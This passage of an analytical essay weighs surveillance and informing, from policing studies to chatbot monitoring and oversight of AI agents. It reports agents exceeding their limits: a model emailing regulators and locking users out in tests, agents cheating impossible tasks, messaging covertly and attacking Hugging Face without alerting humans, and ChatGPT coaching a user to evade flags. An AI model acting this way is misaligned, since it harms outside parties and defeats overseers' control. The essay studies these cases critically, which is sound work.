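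Fair treatment could also matter for a practical reason: people who notice a neighbour behaving oddly, but think the neighbour is probably harmless, may keep quiet if they expect the police to overreact. Tyler and colleagues mention this worry in their discussion of earlier research. It applies most to weak suspicions, which may be all that people outside a plot have.

The survey's correlation doesn't show that fairer policing would produce more tips, because people who like the police for any reason may both call them fair and say that they would help. Almost none of the respondents would have had to act on their answers, since few people ever learn of a terrorist plot. The result also may not hold everywhere. Research in Ghana found that people cooperated with the police mainly for practical benefits, perhaps because of the country's colonial history.

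Tyler and colleagues also cite evidence that unfair measures can affect violence as well as opinion. A study of six British measures against terrorism in Northern Ireland found that violence fell after one large military operation but rose after two other measures. The researchers suspected that wrongful arrests and imprisonment without trial had undermined the British campaign's legitimacy.

Most of the people interviewed by telephone could not have known how closely the police were watching Muslims in New York, because the press did not reveal the programme until 2011. A secret Demographics Unit had been sending plain-clothes officers to cafes, shops and mosques to record where Muslims gathered and what they talked about. This was broad monitoring, because the officers chose places by the religion and origin of the people who used them.

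Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified in 2012 that no conversation recorded in the unit's reports had given him a lead since he arrived in 2006. The department argued that the unit was meant instead to show where a terrorist from a particular country might go to blend in. If so, the number of leads is an incomplete test of the unit. But the programme was secret for most of those years, so it had little chance to deter anyone.

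In *Mapping Muslims* (2013), a report by legal and civil-liberties groups, Muslims in New York said that after learning of the surveillance they avoided talking about politics, suspected newcomers at their mosques of being informers, and were less willing to go to the police. The groups opposed the surveillance and did not interview a random sample, so the report can't show how common these reactions were. It does show how surveillance can stop people from sharing information with one another as well as with the police, which makes it harder for a congregation to learn that a newcomer is dangerous.

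### Young men and street stops

The police also stopped many young New Yorkers openly. In *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy*, Tyler, Fagan and Geller (2014) interviewed 1,261 men aged 18 to 26 by telephone, taking extra respondents from areas with many stops. They scored each man's view of the police from 1 to 4, combining his trust in the police, his sense of a duty to obey them, and whether he thought they shared his values.

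Men whom the police had stopped on the street or in a car in the past year gave an average score of 2.84, compared with 2.93 for the others. The difference is statistically significant but is only 3 percent of the scale. It probably understates the effect of stops, because about 85 percent of the men had been stopped at some point in their lives, including most of those who had not been stopped in the past year. Men who had never been stopped could also have seen the police stop their friends.

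The number of stops and their roughness did not matter much on their own. Whether a man thought the police had acted fairly and lawfully mattered more. But men who experienced more stops, or more intrusive ones, were also more likely to judge them unfair or unlawful. Courtesy may soften a first stop, but it may not make up for repeated ones, because a man stopped for the fifth time with no result has reason to doubt that officers ever had grounds.

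Men who saw the police as less legitimate were less willing to report crimes or act as witnesses, and they admitted to more crime. Tyler and colleagues adjusted for education, criminal record and other characteristics that make a stop more likely, but they surveyed each man only once, so some may have distrusted the police first and judged their stops more harshly as a result.

The small gap may help explain why police records showed no clear recovery in crime reports when New York ended mass stops. The gap is also an average, so men who felt humiliated by officers may have stopped helping the police altogether, while most of the others were not much bothered.

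### A public that accepts false alarms

Some people seem quite willing to accept false positives. European Union countries compare airline passengers' booking records with police databases and with secret criteria for suspicious travel. Critics estimate that even a 99.9 percent accurate system of this kind would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year across the EU. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) asked 1,550 Finnish adults how many false alarms they would accept.

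In April 2023, half the survey's respondents read about screening at an airport and half about screening at a ferry terminal. In both versions, a computer had flagged some of 200 passengers, and police had then examined their personal information and found out which were innocent. The number of innocent people flagged varied at random from 1 to 30, and the number of real criminals from 0 to 4. Each respondent then chose between two statements. One put identifying criminals first, even if it meant more false alarms and more violations of innocent people's privacy. The other put innocent people's privacy first, even if it meant fewer alerts about criminals.

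Each choice set a range for the person's limit. Someone who saw ten false alarms and chose security had a limit between 10 and 200, while someone who chose privacy had a limit below 10. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the typical limit from everyone's answers.

| | Acceptable false alarms among 200 passengers | Share of passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel, all respondents | 25.8 | 12.9% |
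| Air travel, women | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Air travel, men | 22.9 | 11.4% |
| Sea travel, all respondents | 22.1 | 11.1% |
| Sea travel, women | 24.9 | 12.5% |
| Sea travel, men | 19.4 | 9.7% |

Even the lowest of these limits is about a hundred times the error rate of a 99.9 percent accurate system. Wernick and colleagues calculate that police in the EU would have to check about 140,000 passengers a day if the real system flagged people at the rate accepted for air travel.

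The researchers suggest that Finns accept more screening at airports because they are used to it there, and resist its spread to ferries, and that women may have accepted more false alarms because of the high level of violence against women in Finland. The survey didn't test either explanation. Respondents also found it more acceptable for police to stop flagged passengers at an airport than at a ferry terminal, but this difference disappeared when respondents were told that the passenger would miss the departure.

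The exact limits deserve little weight. The statements described general priorities, and someone who always puts security first would choose the same statement whether they saw one false alarm or 30. Nobody saw more than 30, so the survey could not distinguish a person who would accept 35 from one who would accept 150. The model's estimates above 30 therefore rest on assumption.

The number of criminals caught also had no detectable effect on tolerance. Respondents were about as tolerant when the screening caught no criminals as when it caught four, even though, with 26 false alarms, catching four raises precision from zero to 13 percent. Most respondents may have been expressing general support for the police without working out whether this particular search was worthwhile.

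The scenario also limited the harm of a false alarm to some loss of privacy, with no risk of wrongful arrest. Wernick and colleagues assumed that human review always cleared the innocent, because no information about its real accuracy was available, and they acknowledge that this is the best case. A respondent who accepted 26 false alarms under that assumption might have accepted far fewer if one of the 26 people had spent a week in a cell.

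Finns also have unusually high trust in their police, and only 2.1 percent of the sample, about 30 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Most respondents could reasonably assume that the computer would flag someone else. Wernick and colleagues raise this possibility and doubt that people take full account of harm to others.

The Finnish result is good evidence that a majority can support broad monitoring even when they know it makes many mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will inform, because those who know someone dangerous may belong to a small group that the screening flags most often, and that group would make up only a small share of the respondents in a national survey.

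### What people stop reading

The judges who ruled on Germany's search for terrorist sleepers disagreed about whether people who feel watched stop acting freely. In June 2013, internet users learned from Edward Snowden's disclosures that American intelligence agencies might be watching them. Most users had no reason to think anyone had flagged them, so a change in their behaviour would be a reaction to the monitoring itself.

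For *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Visits had been rising before the disclosures, but they dropped suddenly in June 2013 and then continued to fall.

The timing fits a reaction to surveillance, but interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led many readers to such articles, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. A change in the long-run trend is even harder to attribute to one event, because other things can change what people read over a year.

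Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's published figures on search terms and had people rate how sensitive each term was, both personally and in relation to the government. Searches for terms that were sensitive in both ways fell most after the disclosures, and part of the fall was in searches about health. Fading interest in the Boston bombing can't easily explain the fall in health searches.

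Google's figures measure a term's popularity relative to other searches, so a term's share can fall because people search more for other things. Some users may also have switched to another search engine, in which case the disclosures changed where they searched but not what they read. That would still matter to an intelligence agency, because harmless people would have started to hide. The figures also don't show how long any one person stayed cautious.

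The evidence gives some support to the German majority's fear, and it counts against the view that people react only when the police question them. But the evidence is about reading, which is private and easy to give up. Someone who avoids an article about al-Qaeda might still call the police if they found a bomb.

### Informers and distrust in East Germany

Surveillance may also affect trust long after it ends. By 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one unofficial informer for every hundred residents. These informers reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the consequences in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021).

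The researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Each district had its own Stasi office, with some freedom to decide how many informers to recruit, so two neighbouring counties could have similar people and economies but very different numbers of informers. A simple comparison of places with many and few informers would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where residents already distrusted the government.

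After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, took less part in politics, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed. These differences lasted for decades after the Stasi closed. The comparison is much better than a simple one, though the governments of neighbouring districts may have differed in other ways that also had lasting effects.

The study doesn't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of finding out who the informers were. From 1992 Germans could read their own Stasi files, and some learned that a friend or a husband had informed on them. People in heavily watched counties were more likely to discover this. The study also provides little evidence about cameras or databases, which don't give people the same reason to suspect their neighbours.

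The Stasi left distrust behind, but it never lacked informers. Some informed out of conviction, others for favours or because officers had pressured them. A large number of reports is therefore weak evidence that people trust an authority. A state that can punish people for refusing to inform may get plenty of information while it lasts, but police who depend on voluntary calls can lose them as soon as people become afraid to call.

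## Monitoring the people who use AI systems

A person planning an attack may describe it to a chatbot months before any neighbour notices anything. The company running the chatbot can then learn what police would otherwise hear only from an informant. In the garrison town, soldiers watched everyone and residents decided whether to inform. An AI company does both jobs. It screens all its users' conversations, though these contain only what people are willing to type, and its staff decide whether to call the police about a user.

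### Refusing, banning and calling the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violence on ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that would help someone carry out an attack. It also uses software to check what users write and how they behave, partly with classifiers that sort text into categories such as harmless and threatening. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to a deeper investigation. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban.

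Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a similar system in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Its classifiers can give the model extra instructions mid-conversation or stop it from answering. Other software summarises conversations and looks for patterns across the summaries, because a single message from a fraud ring may look innocent. Anthropic can warn users or close their accounts. In November 2025 it said it had banned accounts used in a spying campaign, which it blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, and had worked with the authorities.

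Most users probably learned that OpenAI might call the police from the press, if at all. The company mentioned it in August 2025, partway through a long post titled *Helping people when they need it most*. Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism, a technology site, that people were incensed. The post also said that OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Referring them all would also have been impractical, because no police service could sensibly visit so many people. OpenAI estimated that autumn that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, or about 1.2 million people a week according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

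Companies report far more readily when the evidence is a file. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the American tip line for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, though several reports could concern the same user. Software can compare an uploaded picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a match is strong evidence of what the picture is. London's facial recognition similarly looks for particular faces. A paragraph about a shooting is much harder to classify, because a frightened student or a crime novelist might have written it.

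### An illustration with 1.2 billion users

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Everything else in this example is invented. Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and the screening software flags 99 percent of these users and 0.1 percent of everyone else, a tenth of the false positive rate assumed for the test in the city. Reviewers read every flagged conversation and refer 90 percent of the dangerous users and 1 percent of the harmless ones to the police.

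| Stage | Users planning violence | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1,200 | 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by software | about 1,190 | 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| Referred to police | about 1,070 | 12,000 | 8% |

The software raises about a thousand false flags for every correct one. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing the flags would take about 2,500 full-time staff. Even after this review, the police would receive 12,000 reports a week about harmless people. For half the referrals to be correct, reviewers could wrongly refer only about one in 1,100 of the harmless users they review.

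The company also repeats the search every week. If the software's errors fell on users at random each week, it would flag about 5 percent of harmless users, or some 60 million people, at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, because a novelist who is halfway through a thriller, for example, will still be writing it the next week.

OpenAI could improve these numbers by flagging only long or detailed discussions of an attack, but it would then miss people who say little. Nobody reads the conversations that the software doesn't flag, so the company may learn of a miss only from the news.

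### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Five of those killed at the school were children. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police why.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged extensive activity in which the Tumbler Ridge shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to Mother Jones (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company decided that her messages did not show credible and imminent planning, its standard for a referral. OpenAI also defended its caution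 more generally, telling reporters that over-enforcement can distress a young person and their family, for example when police turn up unannounced (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026).

People suing OpenAI allege that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that leaders vetoed it to protect the company's reputation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions did not prioritise safety. He also denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the lawsuits blame, was involved. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports both accounts, and no court has yet decided between them.

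Closing the account achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened another. OpenAI had software to catch returning users but found the second account only after the police had published her name. According to a later Mother Jones article, summarised in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, ChatGPT advised her on that account to avoid further flags by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, and discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If this is accurate, the model failed at the easiest step, which was refusing to answer. Refusing would not have required anyone to decide whether she was dangerous, and the same refusal would have denied a novelist only some help with a scene.

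British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI says that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Police had already visited the shooter's family home several times over mental health concerns, and she was still able to carry out the attack, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. But those visits also strengthen the case for a referral, because police could have combined the conversations with what they knew from the visits, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations.

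### A lower threshold

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. Reviewers no longer needed a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before referring an account, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

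The company still describes its standard as "imminent and credible" risk, so the change is mostly in how reviewers interpret those words. O'Leary's letter also says OpenAI began refining the criteria several months earlier. The looser reading evidently did not lead anyone to refer the account the company had already closed. The minister's office said OpenAI had reviewed past cases by September, an obvious step whenever a threshold is lowered.

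In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold raises the share of dangerous users whom reviewers refer to the police from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of harmless ones from 1 to 5 percent. Each week, police would hear about 59 more dangerous people and 48,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 800 harmless people for every additional dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. Checking a name against existing records and finding nothing does the person very little harm, unless the report stays on file. Sending armed officers to each address would be a disaster. Someone could also cause such a visit on purpose by typing threats into another person's account.

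Canadian ministers thought OpenAI had been too cautious. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake, and after O'Leary's letter he complained that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary and "grossly insufficient", DW reported. The province's lawsuit also challenges the privacy defence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI already held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy let it give such data to the authorities to protect the public.

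Other critics worried about proposals for AI companies to report users to police. The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that a low legal threshold for reporting would expose harmless users to police investigations and push companies to watch people more closely. He saw no clear difference between a chatbot and email, and doubted that people would want Google to read their messages and report on them. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the sociologist Mike Zajko said that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people, including those with mental health problems, tell chatbots. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a campaign group, warned that the proposals could bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance.

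Geist wanted companies to publish their criteria for referrals and the number they make each year. OpenAI publishes how often governments ask it for data. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and similar material, and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. But these figures cover only cases where an authority approached the company. To judge the referral rule, the public would need to know how many users OpenAI reported on its own initiative, and how many of them turned out to be dangerous.

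Geist also distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may tell people from rules that make companies report what people tell it. Taylor Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to regulate chatbots immediately. Canada's Bill C-34 would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers and to have protocols for crises involving suicide or violence. It was not yet law at the end of September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The requirement on harmful answers would discourage people from confiding in a chatbot less than a duty to report users would, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the user.

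### A referral that led to a guilty plea

At least one referral seems to have worked as intended. In 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT he was going to kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her outside her gym. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents passed the messages to the local sheriff's office, and deputies visited the woman. She told them she was afraid of him and showed them threatening messages he had sent after she blocked his number. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone, and received eight years of probation.

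The woman's evidence matters as much as the referral, because without it police would have had only what he typed, and some of that may have been false. He told ChatGPT that he had guns, but his lawyer says he owned none (IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*). Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend* reports that a judge accepted a plea deal, with the woman's consent, that spared him prison and a felony conviction. Nobody can say whether he would have attacked her, but she was being stalked, and the referral brought her help.

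We can't estimate the precision of OpenAI's referrals from one success and one failure. Both cases became public because something serious had happened. False positives are less likely to become public, since a family whom police visited over a teenager's short story has little reason to call a newspaper.

### Biologists and security researchers

Most users who are wrongly flagged are just refused an answer, and the police are never involved. These mistaken refusals are most common in fields where harmless experts ask the same questions as dangerous amateurs, such as virology and network security.

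Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, including when requests are disguised to get round a model's training. In an automated test, 86 percent of disguised requests succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4 percent against a protected one. On a sample of real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, refused about 0.05 percent of real traffic.

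A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one request in 2,000, which is negligible for most people. But the average doesn't show whose requests are blocked. If one request in 1,000 concerned virology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those requests, the system would block half of all virology questions. A company that reported only the overall rate could truthfully call its system almost free of errors while virologists found it useless. The published rate is therefore weak evidence of how much the system hinders scientists, who would need a figure for their own field.

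Security work has the same difficulty. Security researchers often complain that they need the same things attackers need. For example, a researcher may have to demonstrate a working attack to convince a software company that a flaw is real. A request for help with such an attack doesn't show who will use the answer, so a better classifier can only partly solve the problem.

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions if they prove their identity. Companies can apply for their whole team. OpenAI has offered vetted life scientists something similar, and Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from its biology classifiers. Like targeted monitoring, these schemes base checks on evidence about the individual, but they use evidence in the user's favour to relax the checks.

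Verification can also make the checks on everyone else more precise. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask for attack code and 100 of them are criminals. A classifier flags 90 of the criminals and half of the 9,900 harmless people, so under 2 percent of the people it flags are criminals. If 8,000 of the harmless people verify themselves and are no longer screened, the classifier flags the same 90 criminals but only 950 harmless people, and the share who are criminals rises to about 9 percent.

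Verification disadvantages people who can't or won't verify. A student who is teaching herself to find software flaws has no employer to vouch for her, and a researcher in an authoritarian country may not want to attach his name to his questions. They remain among the unverified users, where the company now has more reason to suspect anyone who asks. Verified accounts also become worth stealing, and a company that stops monitoring them altogether would be relying on an earlier identity check to know who is using them now.

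### When the model itself informs

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that the model that talks to the user, and not only the company's software and reviewers, might inform on people. In tests described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a published document about the new model's behaviour and risks, researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools such as email, and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it found apparent fraud in a drug trial and emailed American regulators.

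Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described the behaviour on social media, and many readers took it for a feature of the product. He deleted the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared in test environments with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. By then, critics were already calling the behaviour a betrayal of users' trust. Theo Browne, a software developer, built a test called SnitchBench and found that models from other companies would also contact the authorities, although his test, like Anthropic's, was set up to invite the behaviour.

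Anthropic's researchers had invented the drug trial and the fraud, so the model accused people of something that had not happened, based on documents it had been given. Anyone with a grudge who could plant forged files in a company's folders might get a model to accuse a rival. A human employee who found such files could ask a colleague about them or notice that the trial's supposed director did not exist. A model with access to only one folder has few ways to check, and the folder may leave out an innocent explanation that everyone in the office has heard.

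Very few business tasks involve serious fraud, so most fraud accusations from a widely used model would probably be false. At OpenAI, a human reviewer at least checks each referral before it is sent.

Anthropic has since decided against letting the model report people on its own. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants the model to behave, accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle. But it tells Claude to treat this as basically ruled out for now, because the model's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no established way to handle such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue. This seems the right policy while nobody has measured how often models accuse innocent people, although it means a model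 may sometimes see a real crime and tell only the person committing it.

### Whether users leave or stop talking

Users who don't want a company to read their conversations can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. If dangerous users are more willing than harmless ones to make that effort, monitoring catches a smaller share of the dangerous users but still flags about as many harmless ones. Van Rootselaar instead opened a second account with the same company. Her case is weak evidence of how other people react, and there is no good public evidence on how many users have moved to unmonitored models because of screening.

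There is a similar gap in the evidence on whether monitoring stops people from seeking help. Many people tell a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts because it feels private. Someone who has frightening thoughts about hurting his father, but no intention of doing so, might talk them through with ChatGPT. If he believes that police could read the conversation, he may tell no one. The company would then lose a warning sign, and he would miss any encouragement from ChatGPT to call a helpline.

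Sensitive searches fell after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and crime reports fell under Secure Communities, so it is plausible that monitoring would make people confide less in chatbots. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not send self-harm cases to the police. That might reassure some users, but many will have heard only that ChatGPT can call the police. The effect could still turn out to be small, because talking to a chatbot is easier than going to a police station, and people share a great deal with companies they say they distrust.

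OpenAI could check whether conversations about suicide or violent thoughts fall after news stories about referrals. The count alone would not show whether users were hiding such thoughts, because news of a shooting also changes what people talk about, and a user who stops mentioning his thoughts looks the same in the data as one who has recovered. A better study would survey users about what they had kept from the chatbot, and compare places where a new referral rule began earlier with places where it began later, much as Gonçalves and colleagues did for Secure Communities.

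## Monitoring AI agents: where the comparison with civilians holds and fails

AI agents often work alongside other agents, so another agent may see misconduct before any person does. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) compares agents that have stopped serving human interests to insurgents who hide in a much larger population. He cites Galula, and Berman and colleagues, on the value of what residents know. He argues that no central monitor can observe every interaction in a large population of agents, so he suggests that developers train ordinary agents to recognise bad conduct in other agents, keep the evidence, and report it concisely to humans or other agents.

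He made the suggestion at the end of his paper but did not test it. His experiments looked at a different way for agents to police each other, by refusing to trade.

### A population of farms

Chassang simulated 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model runs each farm according to a written list of principles, which he calls a constitution. Each round has five steps:

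1. Each farm picks one of two kinds of seed, which differ in how much they yield.
2. The program pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each sees the other's constitution and accepts or refuses a trade. They make beer only if both accept.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. The model revises each farm's constitution in light of what happened that round.
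5. Forty farms close and new ones replace them. A farm that invested more has a better chance of winning the new ones, which inherit its constitution.

Sending beer to humans doesn't help a farm grow, so selfish constitutions spread unless other farms refuse to trade with farms that have them. Chassang tried four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

| Starting constitution | Beer sent to humans | Share of all beer | Trades completed |
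|---|---|---|---|
| Give humans half and trade with anyone | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't promise humans at least 40% | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective in the same way | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Enforce these rules flexibly | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The flexible farms applied all their restrictions only if humans had received more than 40 percent of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise they just required a partner to give humans something. They also reduced their own giving from 50 percent to 30 when a partner had made no commitment to humans.

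Strict enforcement fails when selfish farms are common. Suppose a share u of farms is selfish, and the rest are enforcers, which give away half their beer and trade only with each other. An enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and has half its beer left to invest, so it invests 0.5 × (1 − u) on average. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms but invests all its beer, so it invests u on average. Enforcers therefore grow faster only while fewer than a third of farms are selfish. Above that level, selfish farms grow faster because enforcers have too few partners to make up for the beer they give away. Flexible farms do better because they stop making sacrifices when they are outnumbered.

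Farms under the flexible constitution sent humans about a quarter more beer than farms under either stricter rule, though the statistical evidence for the difference is borderline (p-values of about 5 percent). Alignment still declined over time. Under the other three constitutions, humans got only about 6 percent of the beer in the last 20 rounds. Over successive revisions, the farms weakened their commitments, attached conditions to them, or replaced them with notes about which seeds grew best, but they seldom dropped them outright.

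The simulation also assumes away the identification problem. Each farm can see its partner's principles before deciding whether to trade, whereas a garrison can't directly see residents' loyalties. Chassang calls this the main assumption to relax and suggests that agents could judge each other by past choices instead.

Adding mistakes to his formula shows how much the result depends on enforcers judging partners accurately. If an enforcer wrongly refuses one good partner in ten and wrongly accepts one selfish partner in ten, two good farms trade only 81 percent of the time, because both have to accept. Selfish farms then start to outgrow enforcers once they make up 24 percent of the population, compared with 33 percent when enforcers make no mistakes. If enforcers misjudge one partner in five, the threshold falls to 12 percent. If they misjudge more than about 27 percent, even a single selfish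 farm grows faster than the enforcers. Agents that punish on poor information can therefore help the agents they mean to exclude.

### What bystander agents did in July 2026

Some agents had a real opportunity to report each other in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI says it intends agents to be isolated from one another in most of its tests. But many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages.

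METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Three researchers from outside OpenAI spent six days at the company and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

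The researchers used software to search about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and found no agent that had alerted a human. Between three and six had thought about it. One considered reporting some exposed passwords and concluded that this wasn't its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents that saw no way to reach a person did not try to find a way. Some posted on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it found a private key in the logs.

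Few agents even refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. At most about 50 stayed out, and some of those may just have been busy with something else. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed away. Chassang quotes OpenAI's account of an agent that refused, calling the attack "clearly unethical". Many of the agents that joined in had noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

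An agent's refusal did little good on its own, because the other agents carried on and nobody outside learned of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had broken into another company until Hugging Face disclosed it. The useful information came from the victim, as it often does with ordinary crime.

Kalyvas's residents keep quiet out of sympathy or fear, but neither is among the main reasons METR lists for the agents' silence. The agents seem more like people who have never heard of a tip line and don't think calling one is their job. If so, clear instructions and an easy way to reach a person might have changed the result, but the incident can't show this because the agents had neither.

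In one exchange, an agent did restrain another. An agent with access to stolen email credentials considered writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This gives some support to Chassang's hope that agents can enforce norms among themselves. But the group enforcing this norm was breaking into a company at the time, so an agent that reports only to its peers may get their approval to continue.

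### Paying agents to inform

One response is to reward agents for reporting. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, borrow the idea from competition law, which often spares the first cartel member who confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Idowu and colleagues propose immunity for the first agent that reports a conspiracy and smaller concessions for later ones. They also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents with objectives that reward exposing others.

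In an invented example, two trading agents secretly fix prices. Each gains 10 if the overseer doesn't find out and loses 30 if the overseer does, which has a 10 percent chance of happening without a report. If both keep quiet, each can expect 6. The first to report gets immunity and 7, while the other loses 30. Reporting is better whatever the other agent does. If the other keeps quiet, reporting brings 7 instead of an expected 6. If the other reports too, each has an even chance of being first, so reporting brings an average loss of 11.5, compared with a certain loss of 30 for keeping quiet.

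This scheme may fail if the agents are copies of one model. If each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, the realistic outcomes are that both keep quiet and get 6, or both report and lose 11.5 on average, so silence looks better. Human conspirators sometimes trust each other too, but they can't be nearly as sure that they think alike.

Immunity suits the July incident in one respect, because every agent on the message board had already used a channel it was not supposed to have and would have exposed its own conduct by reporting. An unauthorised immigrant who witnesses a crime is in a similar position. However, METR does not list fear of exposure among the agents' main reasons for keeping quiet, so immunity might not have made them more likely to report.

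It's also unclear how much personal rewards would have mattered to these agents. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, and one concluded, "Sacrifice rational." But that agent had also reasoned that it might already have almost no chance of succeeding, because it had seen an answer in a way it thought would disqualify it. Agents in that position had little to lose, so even a modest reward for reporting might have appealed to them.

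Rewards can also encourage false accusations, so developers would need to penalise reports that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a correct report earns R and a wrong one costs P. An agent that cares only about its score gains from reporting when it thinks the probability of misconduct, p, is high enough that

p × R > (1 − p) × P, which means p > P / (R + P)

If the reward for a correct report (R) equals the penalty for a false one (P), the agent reports whenever misconduct seems more likely than not. If the penalty is a ninth of the reward, the agent reports once the probability reaches 10 percent, and as many as nine in ten of its reports could be wrong. Police can't set the threshold at which a resident calls them in this way. The method works only if the agent judges probabilities well and somebody checks the reports.

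The person checking would also need to know which agent sent each report. On the July message board, any agent could post under another's name, and at least one did so by accident. By 13 July, some agents had started signing important messages cryptographically. Without a similar safeguard, a misbehaving agent could file reports under another's name or flood the channel, much as insurgents jammed tip lines in Iraq.

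Punishment is harder to apply to agents than to people. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, so a sanctioned agent can return as a new one with a clean record. Stopping an agent also may not remove what it has learned. The agent that started the July message board passed a file of its findings to a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others.

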